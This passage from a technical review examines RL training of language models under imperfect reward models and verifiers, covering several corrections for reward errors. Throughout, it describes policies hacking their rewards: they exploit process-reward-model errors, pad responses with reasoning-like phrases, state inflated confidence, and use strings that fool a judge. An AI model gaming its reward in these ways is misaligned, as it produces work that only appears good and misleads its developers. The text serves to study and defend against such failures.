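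Lv and colleagues report that responses were much longer and contained visible step-by-step reasoning when they corrected their more accurate reward models. They do not claim this for the 65% model. They print two responses from the policy trained with the corrected 85% model, and acknowledge that both have flaws. In one, the policy plans a slide presentation on statistical charts for primary-school pupils and then follows the plan. In the other, it works through a physics problem at the end of a long conversation.

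The only win rate for this policy size compares two corrected reward models. The 85% model was five points ahead of the 75% one, much as the uncorrected models had been with the 7-billion-parameter policy. Nobody compared the corrected policy's answers with those of the untrained model or the policy trained on original scores. The three graduate students judged only answers from the larger policies, and there is no sign of repeat runs. The claim that the correction restored reasoning in the small model therefore depends on response-length curves and two selected examples.

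Response length is a particularly weak measure here because Lv and colleagues used it to design the correction. They first gave the phrase reward a weight of 1, which hardly changed the average response length compared with training on the original scores. They then tried smaller weights and chose 0.1 because it made the responses much longer, so the long responses that the corrected rewards also produced in the small model are less surprising.

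No independent team appears to have published a replication of the correction, for small or large policies. The study is still a first-version preprint from May 2025. Gupta and Joshi's survey covers the study's flipped-reward experiments but mostly leaves out reward models trained on human preferences.

### Why the small policy may have stopped responding

Size alone doesn't explain the failure. In mathematics, the same 3-billion-parameter model learned even with 40% of its rewards flipped. It also reached high peak performance when Lv and colleagues rewarded only the phrases. Something about the open-ended task or its reward models must have contributed.

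Lv and colleagues favour the explanation that the reward model gives some responses lower scores than they deserve, and that the bonus returns part of the missing reward. This loss could hurt a small model more than a large one, as in the earlier example of a choice between long reasoning and a direct answer. But if the reward model's errors were random, 85% accuracy would mean a J of about 0.7, compared with 0.2 in the mathematics run that succeeded. For this explanation to hold, reasoning would have to help the model far less on open-ended questions than in mathematics. A policy that gained nothing from reasoning should also have switched to direct answers, which are much longer than a few tokens.

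Low variance in the rewards is another possible explanation. The 85% model's scores varied widely across the validation set, but other models had written those responses. If the small policy's own answers were all about equally poor, their scores may have been nearly equal, and the phrase bonus would have accounted for most of the differences between them. Razin and colleagues' proof that the best reward model depends on the policy makes this plausible. But low variance should slow learning, so it explains a rapid fall in length only if noise happened to push the policy toward shorter responses. Without a penalty for drift, nothing would then have pulled the policy back.

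A third possibility, which Lv and colleagues don't discuss, is that the reward models overrated near-empty answers. The people who labelled HelpSteer3 compared real attempts to help, so the reward models probably saw few answers of only a few tokens, and their scores for such answers could be badly wrong. If a near-empty answer scored 0.42 and a typical real attempt by the 3-billion-parameter policy scored 0.40, training would favour near-empty answers. It would not do so for a 7-billion-parameter policy whose real attempts scored 0.60. A bonus for 12 phrases in its thinking would raise the small policy's real attempt to 0.43, above the near-empty answer, which gets no bonus.

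This guess would explain why the same reward models worked for the larger policy, why the responses became so short and why a tiny bonus was enough to prevent that. Researchers could check it with little compute by running near-empty answers through the reward models. Policies trained with a judge that marks answers right or wrong have failed in a similar way. Gupta and Joshi report that in the experiment where 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, the policies mostly ended up producing empty outputs, and this behaviour had become fixed within about 170 steps. Lv and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter policy on HelpSteer3 for 200 steps.

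The correction might also have worked simply by rewarding the phrases. A policy that adds 12 of them to its thinking gains 0.03 whenever its answer scores below 0.5. This bonus is small compared with the standard deviation of the 85% model's scores, which was 0.44, but it always raises the score, while random differences average out over many responses. If every answer qualified for the bonus, about 1,700 responses with the phrases and 1,700 without would be enough to detect it. A policy generated 512 responses per step at the mathematics settings, so this would take about seven steps.

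If this is the whole explanation, the small policy learned to write text that looks like reasoning, and its answers may not have improved. The win rates of the 7-billion-parameter policy are evidence that the larger model's answers did improve, but no comparable test exists for the smaller one. The explanation also doesn't easily explain why a bonus ten times as large had a weaker effect. Perhaps the policy collected the larger bonus without writing much more, since each phrase counts only once and all 40 would fit into a few paragraphs. But that wouldn't explain why the smaller bonus made responses longer.

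*LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) gives separate evidence that rewarding longer reasoning can restore it. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, rated conversations on subjective criteria. On one criterion, its F1 score (where 1 is perfect) was 0.805 with reasoning and 0.748 without. Ordinary GRPO training lowered the score to 0.749, erasing the benefit of reasoning. A reward that tied the length of the reasoning to the accuracy of the rating raised the score to 0.851. Of two other approaches in the paper, one led to endless made-up text and the other to filler.

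That policy had 7 billion parameters, so a loss of useful reasoning on subjective tasks isn't specific to small models. The successful reward links longer reasoning to accurate results, while the correction by Lv and colleagues gives a bonus only to responses whose answers scored badly.

### Step scores as the reward for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy

A learned reward has also ruined the training of a small policy in mathematics, where researchers can measure the damage exactly. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) used a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution instead of the whole response, and multiplied the step scores to get the reward. A solution with ten steps that each score 0.95 gets a reward of about 0.60. If the model wrongly scores one of those steps 0.2, the reward for the whole solution drops to 0.13.

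The policies were Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, trained on MATH with eight responses per problem. The process reward model had 7 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 and on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems.

| Reward during training | 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5B, MATH-500 | 7B, GSM8K | 7B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | 71.11% | 39.80% | 92.33% | 61.67% |
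| Product of step scores | 31.16% | 14.20% | 92.00% | 61.00% |
| Separate step scores | 67.7% | 34.00% | – | – |
| Checker, with the product as a fallback | 71.00% | 39.60% | – | – |
| Checker, with separate step scores as a fallback (VeriGate) | 72.10% | 41.60% | 92.33% | 62.33% |

Using the product as the reward lowered the small policy's GSM8K score by 40 points but barely changed the large one's. Small models may be more vulnerable to a faulty reward, but differences in the training setups could also have contributed to this gap. The small policy could write at most 512 tokens per response, while the large one could write up to 2,048. Agrawal and colleagues also updated all of the small policy's parameters but trained the large one with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and may limit how far a policy can drift.

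The token limit could matter because the process reward model overrated long responses. Among wrong solutions, those with high scores generally had more words and more steps than those with low scores. A policy that learned to write longer solutions might hit the 512-token limit before it reached an answer. Agrawal and colleagues don't test this. Training both model sizes with the same limit would help to separate the effect of size from that of the setup.

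Gupta and Joshi give good evidence of reward hacking. When they trained on problems that were hard for the policy, the product of the step scores rose quickly while the share of correct answers stayed almost flat. A second process reward model, Math-Shepherd, gave the resulting solutions an average of only 0.03, compared with 0.51 from the model used in training. The solutions from VeriGate averaged 0.14 and 0.20, although about as few were correct. Gupta and Joshi also cite a related experiment in which 43% of a policy's gain in reward from a process reward model vanished when researchers rephrased its responses, which means that much of the gain had come from wording.

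The process reward model also separated correct from incorrect solutions less well on harder problems. Its scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH-500, but many correct solutions to a harder set of training problems got low scores. Agrawal and colleagues describe this as worse calibration, though they show score distributions for correct and incorrect solutions rather than computing a calibration error. Such a reward is least reliable on the problems where a small policy needs the most help.

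The rest of the table shows that the policy's size and the reward model's accuracy do not fully explain the damage. With separate step scores, the same small policy scored 67.7% on GSM8K after training with the same reward model and no answer checker. Each step's credit is its own score plus the scores of all later steps, so scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 become 1.9, 1.0 and 0.2. Training then compares these values with the average over all steps in the group of responses.

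VeriGate uses the step scores only when the answer checker rejects all eight responses in a group, because GRPO then has nothing to learn from. This happens in about 66% of groups if the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, but in only 6% if it solves the problem 30% of the time. Applying the same restriction to the product of the step scores brought the small policy back to 71%, so the restriction alone prevented most of the harm. Open-ended questions like those in HelpSteer3 have no such checker, so this approach won't work there.

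Two further results from Agrawal and colleagues weaken the case for a simple link between small size and collapse. In one, they trained the 1.5-billion-parameter policy only on 2,969 problems that it still failed after a first round of training. Using the product of the step scores as the reward led to 64.5% on GSM8K, compared with 49.4% for the answer checker, which rarely gave any reward on these problems. In the other, they replaced the process reward model with Math-Shepherd, which is weaker. The policy, apparently the small one again, reached 36.2% on MATH-500, up from 14.2% with the stronger reward model. The more accurate model may have led to worse results because its errors were easier for the policy to exploit.

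### Other results from small models

Small policies can also be more vulnerable because they help create the errors in their own rewards. *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning* (Roy, Hajimirsadeghi and colleagues, 2025) tests a method that treats the policy's most common answer as correct. This removes the need for an answer key, but a weak policy's most common answer is often wrong. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 for four sizes of Qwen2.5.

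| Parameters | Before training | Trained on the majority answer | Trained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.4% | 0.0% | 33.8% |
| 1.5 billion | 3.8% | 53.6% | 57.4% |
| 3 billion | 54.2% | 63.8% | 64.4% |
| 7 billion | 58.2% | 73.6% | 73.8% |

The smallest model could improve, since it learned from correct labels. Early in training, its attempts at a problem often included no correct answer, so the majority answer was wrong. Roy and colleagues avoided the collapse by starting with easy problems, adding generated practice problems and ignoring any problem on which no two attempts agreed. The model then reached 32.8%, close to its result with correct labels.

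The collapsed policy's GSM8K score matches the untrained model's to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error. The 1.5-billion-parameter model started at 3.8% on MATH-500 but 55% on GSM8K, so much of its gain probably came from learning the answer format. Still, the 3-billion-parameter model did almost as well with majority answers as with correct labels, which is further evidence that models of this size can learn from a faulty reward.

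Roy and colleagues also found that the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter models produced reasoning of similar length, although the larger model was far more accurate. This is another reason not to rely on the length curves in the HelpSteer3 experiment.

In the clearest contrary result, a 4-billion-parameter policy improved under an ordinary reward model. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 chat prompts from UltraFeedback, using PPO without a penalty for drift. They used a public 8-billion-parameter reward model without correcting its scores for reasoning phrases. The policy's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 71.6% to 79.2%, almost the same as the 79.8% it reached when trained on mathematics problems with an answer checker. On the AIME exams of 2024 to 2026, its accuracy rose from 7.7% to 11.7%, compared with 14.3% with the checker.

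Better formatting explains little of this gain. Yin and colleagues classified the policy's mistakes on MATH-500 and found that reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 20.0% of responses, while correct solutions with badly formatted answers fell from 1.8% to 0.8%. Reward models with 3 and 4 billion parameters gave similar results in mathematics. Yin and colleagues also applied the method to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and say that their findings hold across model families.

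So an uncorrected reward model doesn't always suppress reasoning in a small policy, even when the policy trains only on open-ended prompts. But Yin and colleagues' experiment differed from the one that failed in several ways. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, which is newer and stronger than the Qwen-2.5-3B that Lv and colleagues used. Their reward model scored the whole response, including any reasoning, while Lv and colleagues hid the reasoning from theirs. It was also a public model trained on a large set of human preferences, whereas Lv and colleagues trained theirs on about 38,500 HelpSteer3 questions. Any of these differences could have prevented a collapse. Training Qwen-2.5-3B on HelpSteer3 with the public reward model, with the reasoning hidden in one run and visible in another, would show whether the original failure came from the policy, the reward model or the decision to score only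 the answer.

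## Other ways of correcting the reward

The phrase bonus that Lv and colleagues added to low scores relies on a guess about which scores are wrong. Developers who can measure a verifier's mistakes can instead use its error rates in the training update, or have a second model recheck the verdicts that are most often wrong. They can also retrain a reward model to reduce a particular bias once they have found it.

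### The backward correction

When errors are random, the expected reward is FPR + J · r, where r is the reward that a perfect verifier would give. Solving for r gives the backward correction:

corrected reward = (observed reward − FPR) / J

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, tested the correction with a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.2, so J was 0.7. An accepted response then receives 0.9/0.7, or 1.29, and a rejected one receives −0.14. The verifier accepts 80% of correct responses, so their corrected rewards average 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, which is 1. The rewards for wrong responses average 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14, which is 0. These are the averages a perfect verifier would give, although many individual rewards are still wrong.

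This correction makes the rewards more variable. If the verifier flips a share f of its verdicts, the corrected rewards of equally good responses have a standard deviation of √(f(1 − f)) / J.

| Share flipped | J | Reward if accepted | Reward if rejected | Standard deviation | Responses needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.13 | −0.13 | 0.38 | 14 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 1.50 | −0.50 | 0.87 | 75 |
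| 40% | 0.2 | 3.00 | −2.00 | 2.45 | 600 |
| 45% | 0.1 | 5.50 | −4.50 | 4.97 | 2,475 |

The last column gives the number of responses needed to reduce the sampling error of the average reward to 0.1. The average rewards of good and bad responses differ by 1 in every row, but at 45% flips it takes thousands of responses to see that difference clearly. The correction enlarges the signal and the noise by the same factor, so it adds no information about which responses are good.

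Ordinary GRPO cancels the correction completely, as it does any other shift or rescaling of the rewards. Cai and colleagues therefore divide by a fixed or slowly changing number instead of the group's standard deviation.

Even then, once the average is subtracted, the backward correction only divides the advantage by J. If J is the same for every prompt, this enlarges the steps and makes the reward count for more relative to the KL penalty for drift. Common optimisers mostly undo a uniform change in step size, so the main effect is probably the weaker penalty. With a KL weight of 0.01 and a J of 0.7, the correction has almost the same effect as lowering the KL weight to 0.007. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that such a factor can be read as a change in the learning rate or in the balance between reward and penalty.

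### The forward correction

The forward correction avoids dividing by J. It replaces the advantage with a weight that depends only on the verdict and the false-negative rate:

- accepted response: FNR
- rejected response: FNR − 1

With a false-negative rate of 0.2, these weights are +0.2 and −0.8. A correct response gets an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, so it adds nothing to the expected update. A wrong response gets 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, which is −J. Making wrong responses less likely makes correct ones more likely, because the probabilities sum to one. The expected update points in the same direction as with a perfect verifier and is J times as large.

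That is also the expected update without any correction. The forward weight is the observed reward minus a constant, 1 − FNR, and subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the expected update. Cai and colleagues point this out, but add that the constant still matters in practice because batches are finite and GRPO clips its updates. If the verifier rejects all eight responses to a prompt, GRPO without the correction gets no learning signal from that prompt, while the forward correction gives each response a weight of −0.8.

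Their robustness test fits this reading. They gave the algorithm false-negative rates from 0.1 to 0.3, when the true rate was 0.2. The forward correction performed about equally well across this range. The backward correction got worse when they overestimated the error rates, because that makes the divisor too small.

In the main synthetic test, which used five random seeds, both corrections beat uncorrected training and came close to training with correct rewards. Cai and colleagues also tested errors that depended on the answer's format. The verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers. It rejected 5% of correct answers in safe formats and 45% in risky ones. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 20.3% on six mathematics benchmarks before training, 17.6% after uncorrected training, 31.2% after training with the backward correction and 31.9% after training with the forward correction.

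The gains are large, but the uncorrected result is surprising, because J was between 0.35 and 0.75 in that test and theory predicts only slower learning at such values. Lv and colleagues' Qwen models learned even at a J of 0.2, although their Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 0.4. In another test, uncorrected noise lowered Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 73.9% to 43.9%. Both corrections prevented this. A weaker signal alone should not cause such a large drop, so the uncorrected runs may have been unstable for some other reason. A run with a fixed baseline chosen without knowing the error rates would show whether the corrections depend on those rates or whether dropping GRPO's usual scaling is enough.

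### Estimating the false-negative rate during training

For real checkers, Cai and colleagues assume that false positives are negligible and estimate the false-negative rate during training. They send a random tenth of the checker's rejections to TinyV, a small judging model. Suppose the checker accepts 400 of 1,024 responses and rejects 624. TinyV rechecks about 62 of the rejections and overturns 14. That implies about 140 false negatives in the batch, so the estimated rate is 140/(140 + 400), or 26%. They smooth the estimate across batches with a running average.

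The table gives average accuracy on the same six benchmarks.

| Policy | Checker alone | Checker and rechecks | Checker, rechecks and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 1.5B trained on R1's outputs | 50.8% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 15.9% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The full method beats the checker alone by 1.4 to 2.4 points, a much smaller gain than in the synthetic tests. With eight attempts per problem, two of the four policies do better with the full method and two do slightly worse. So the correction may have made some policies more reliable without widening the range of problems they can solve.

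The rechecks alone lowered accuracy in three of the four policies, probably because only a tenth of the rejections are rechecked. If the checker wrongly rejects four equally good responses, TinyV may restore the reward for one and leave the other three at zero. That creates a false difference within the group, like the single-response flips that did the most harm in Plesner and colleagues' experiments.

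### Correcting a reward model's errors

El Mansouri and colleagues apply the backward correction to reward models. They first turn the scores into verdicts by accepting every positive score. To estimate the error rates, they set aside 20% of the training problems, whose answers are known (1,494 examples for GSM8K). They corrupt half of these by changing numbers in the solutions, then count how often the reward model accepts a corrupted solution or rejects an intact one. The other 80% need no answer key.

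By their own bound, the estimate of J can be off by about 18% to 24% with 747 examples of each kind. Such an error changes only the scale of the update. A larger problem is that a policy's own mistakes may be harder to detect than altered numbers, which would make the true false-positive rate higher than the estimate.

They used Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, so the correction doesn't cancel.

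| Policy | Reward model | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 72.61% | 74.88% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B-RM | 70.90% | 73.20% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 63.98% | 68.50% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B-RM | 52.52% | 59.21% |

These are GSM8K scores. On programming problems, with a reward model that accepted 53% of bad programs, the correction added 1.5 points for Qwen and 0.1 for Llama.

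For ordinary GRPO, El Mansouri and colleagues replace the observed standard deviation with an estimate of what it would be without errors. They subtract the flips' contribution from the variance of the corrected rewards. If 20% of responses are correct and the error rates are 0.1 and 0.2, the corrected rewards have a variance of 0.372. The flips account for 0.212 of it, which leaves 0.16, the variance under a perfect verifier. The estimate can fail in small groups. With five responses and error rates of 0.3 and 0.4, a group with a single accepted response gives an estimate of zero, and an arbitrary minimum then sets the size of the update.

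This method raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy from 76.47% to 79.12% with one reward model and from 72.37% to 75.18% with the other. Every run used the same fixed seed. In one condition, El Mansouri and colleagues corrected the rewards and then divided by the standard deviation as usual. By their own algebra, this produces the same advantages as no correction, yet accuracy with the first reward model was 72.82% instead of 76.47%. They take the drop as evidence that both parts of their method are necessary. But if the advantages were identical, the drop shows that two equivalent runs can differ by 3.7 points, which is more than the full method gained with either reward model.

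The Dr. GRPO results are more convincing, because the correction helped in all 16 comparisons with injected errors, across five policies of up to 4 billion parameters. However, it often recovered only part of the loss. Qwen3-4B scored 52.2% on MATH with correct rewards, 24.9% with error rates of 0.3 and 0.4, and 31.6% after correction. Most of these experiments also left out GRPO's usual clipping, which helped about as much as the correction did in a 50-step test with Llama-3.2-1B on GSM8K.

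| False-positive and false-negative rates | Neither | Clipping only | Correction only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 51.3% | 57.0% | 58.0% | 61.0% |
| 0.2 and 0.3 | 47.0% | 53.8% | 52.8% | 58.8% |
| 0.3 and 0.4 | 41.8% | 48.5% | 47.4% | 56.2% |

The correction still adds several points on top of ordinary clipping, so developers should try it. They should also try a lower KL weight, which needs no labelled data or other extra resources.

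### Why these corrections fail on the policy's own mistakes

Both corrections treat all correct responses alike and all wrong responses alike. This assumption doesn't hold for the wrong labels that Zhu and Kang built from a model's own answers. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed on these labels even with the true error rates.

In the earlier example of a label that matches a common mistake, the expected advantages were +0.60 for the mistake and −0.40 for the correct answer. With 40% of problems mislabelled in this way, the average J was 0.37. Dividing the advantages by this average gives +1.62 and −1.08, so the correction pushes the policy harder in the wrong direction. The forward correction also gives the mistake a higher weight than the correct answer, so it fails too.

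Estimating J separately for each problem would not solve this. J is about −0.57 on the mislabelled problem, so dividing by it would reverse the preference for the mistake. But the verifier rejects the correct answer and all the other wrong answers alike, so the correction would encourage them all equally. No arithmetic on the verdicts can separate responses that always get the same verdict, so the developer has to find and replace the bad labels.

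Exploitable errors cause a similar failure. If a phrase makes a judge accept anything, a response containing it gets as high a corrected reward as a real solution. Cai and colleagues show that the bias remaining after correction depends on how strongly the verifier's errors are tied to features of the text that the policy controls. According to Gupta and Joshi, neither team tested its correction against such an error.

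### Rechecking rejected answers

A more direct remedy is to replace wrong verdicts with right ones. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) first measured how many of a rule-based checker's rejections were mistakes. They counted a rejected answer as correct if two language models both labeled it correct. By this test, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. The researchers read 200 of these and disagreed with the models on only one. Most of the checker's mistakes came from ordinary words in an answer, from formatting, or from notation, such as an interval written as an inequality.

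(The 38.5% is a share of rejections. The checker's false-negative rate, which is a share of correct answers, could be much lower.)

The checker's mistakes left GRPO with nothing to learn from on some questions. Early in training, the checker marked every response wrong for about 50% of the questions, while the language models did so for only 35%. The policy had therefore solved about 15% of the questions at least once without being rewarded. These figures may be unusually high, because Xu and colleagues chose questions that a strong model had apparently got wrong in three of four attempts, and such questions are more likely to have answers that the checker can't recognise.

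TinyV is a judging model with 1.5 billion parameters that rechecks only the answers a checker has rejected. Gupta and Joshi report that it raised average accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer. On a set of problems that Xu and colleagues built to be hard to check, TinyV's improvement reached 10%. Huang and colleagues gained 2.3 points with a similar combination of checker and judge, but training took 25.7% longer.

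Like Huang and colleagues' judges, TinyV can add false positives that a policy learns to exploit. Its false-positive rate is unreported, and successful training runs don't rule out this weakness.

Gupta and Joshi describe an attempt to repair such weaknesses, in which researchers searched for short strings that fooled a judge and then fine-tuned the judge to reject them. Over ten training runs, this cut the average number of false positives from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred on two datasets. A new search still found strings that fooled the repaired judges 9% to 31% of the time, so a policy that explores more than these did might find them.

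### Reward models that favour stated confidence

Rechecking requires a right answer, but in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found a bias in the reward models used in RLHF that developers can correct even when there is no right answer. They took pairs of responses from RewardBench and added a line stating a confidence from 0 to 10. When two copies of the same response differed only in that number, the reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, even if the response was bad. One of the models was ArmoRM, which Razin and colleagues used as their standard of true quality.

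Any policy can exploit this bias by learning to state a higher confidence score. Models trained with RLHF stated high confidence far more often than the same models before RLHF, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the reward model's bias was the cause.

The first remedy, PPO-M, fine-tunes the reward model before training the policy. Each preferred response y⁺ and each rejected response y⁻ appears once with a high stated confidence and once with a low one. The reward model learns to minimise

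−log σ(R(y⁺, high) − R(y⁺, low)) − log σ(R(y⁻, low) − R(y⁻, high))

The reward model learns to prefer confidence on good responses and doubt on bad ones. The preferences come from existing datasets, so nobody has to label new data. After this training, the reward model ranked responses without a stated confidence about as well as before.

PPO-C leaves the reward model unchanged. It removes the confidence statement, scores the rest of the response, and adjusts that score:

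adjusted reward = R + 2 · (R − R̄) · (s − 0.5)

Here R is the score without the confidence statement, R̄ is a running average of past scores, and s is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. If the running average is 1.0, a response that scores 1.5 receives 1.9 with a stated confidence of 0.9 and 1.2 with a confidence of 0.2. A response that scores 0.5 receives 0.1 with a confidence of 0.9 and 0.8 with a confidence of 0.2.

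The formula simplifies to R̄ + 2s(R − R̄). Because this is linear in s, a policy maximizes its reward by stating 100% confidence when its expected score is above average and 0% when it is below. The weakness is that the formula doesn't reward a policy for stating 70% confidence when it is right 70% of the time.

Leng and colleagues tested both methods on Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B with six datasets. Compared with ordinary PPO, both methods lowered the expected calibration error of the policies' stated confidence, with similar or better accuracy. On GSM8K, PPO-M lowered Llama3-8B's calibration error by 6.44 points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points. The policies also kept their abilities in open-ended conversation. As a control, the researchers asked for confidence but kept the original reward model. Calibration was worse than with PPO-M, so the repaired reward model accounts for at least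 part of the benefit.

The calibration error here is the policy's, although the paper's subtitle calls this "reward calibration". A reward model could stop favoring responses that state high confidence and still imply 95% certainty about pairs it ranks correctly only 75% of the time.

A perfect answer checker can also make a policy overconfident. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a justified answer, and admitting doubt gets no reward. RLCR, presented at ICLR in 2026, subtracts a penalty of (q − c)² from this reward, where q is the confidence the policy states and c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. Unlike PPO-C, RLCR rewards a policy most for stating its true probability of being correct. For example, a policy that is right 70% of the time has an average penalty of 0.21 if it states 70% and 0.30 if it states 100%.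 DCPO, presented at ICML in 2026, trains accuracy and confidence as separate objectives so that they interfere less with each other. Both methods aim to make the policy better at estimating whether its answers are correct, but neither corrects a reward that marks wrong answers as correct.

### Which method suits which error

| Method | Errors in the tests | What it needs | What researchers measured |
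|---|---|---|---|
| Backward and forward corrections | Random and format-dependent errors; a checker's false negatives | Error rates, or rechecks of about a tenth of rejections | Accuracy |
| Noise-corrected GRPO | Random errors; reward models for mathematics and code | Known answers for 20% of the problems | Accuracy |
| TinyV | A checker's false negatives | A second model; 6% more time per step | Accuracy |
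| PPO-M | Preference for stated confidence | Fine-tuning the reward model | Accuracy and stated confidence |
| PPO-C | Preference for stated confidence | Prompts that ask for confidence | Accuracy and stated confidence |

The gains in the first three rows come from problems with checkable answers. Unlike Lv and colleagues in their work on the phrase bonus, none of these teams made the appearance of reasoning its main outcome. A policy that gains two points may be reasoning better, or it may be writing its answers in a form the checker accepts.

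For open-ended questions, PPO-M is the most useful method to copy, because it needs only a suspected bias and ordinary preference data. Lv and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter policy shrank its responses to a few tokens, possibly because the reward models overrated near-empty answers. A developer could fine-tune those reward models on pairs of a real attempt and a near-empty answer, with the attempt always marked as preferred, and then retrain the policy without the bonus for phrases such as "let me check". If the responses stayed long, the problem would be how the reward models scored short answers, and the phrase bonus would have been an indirect fix.
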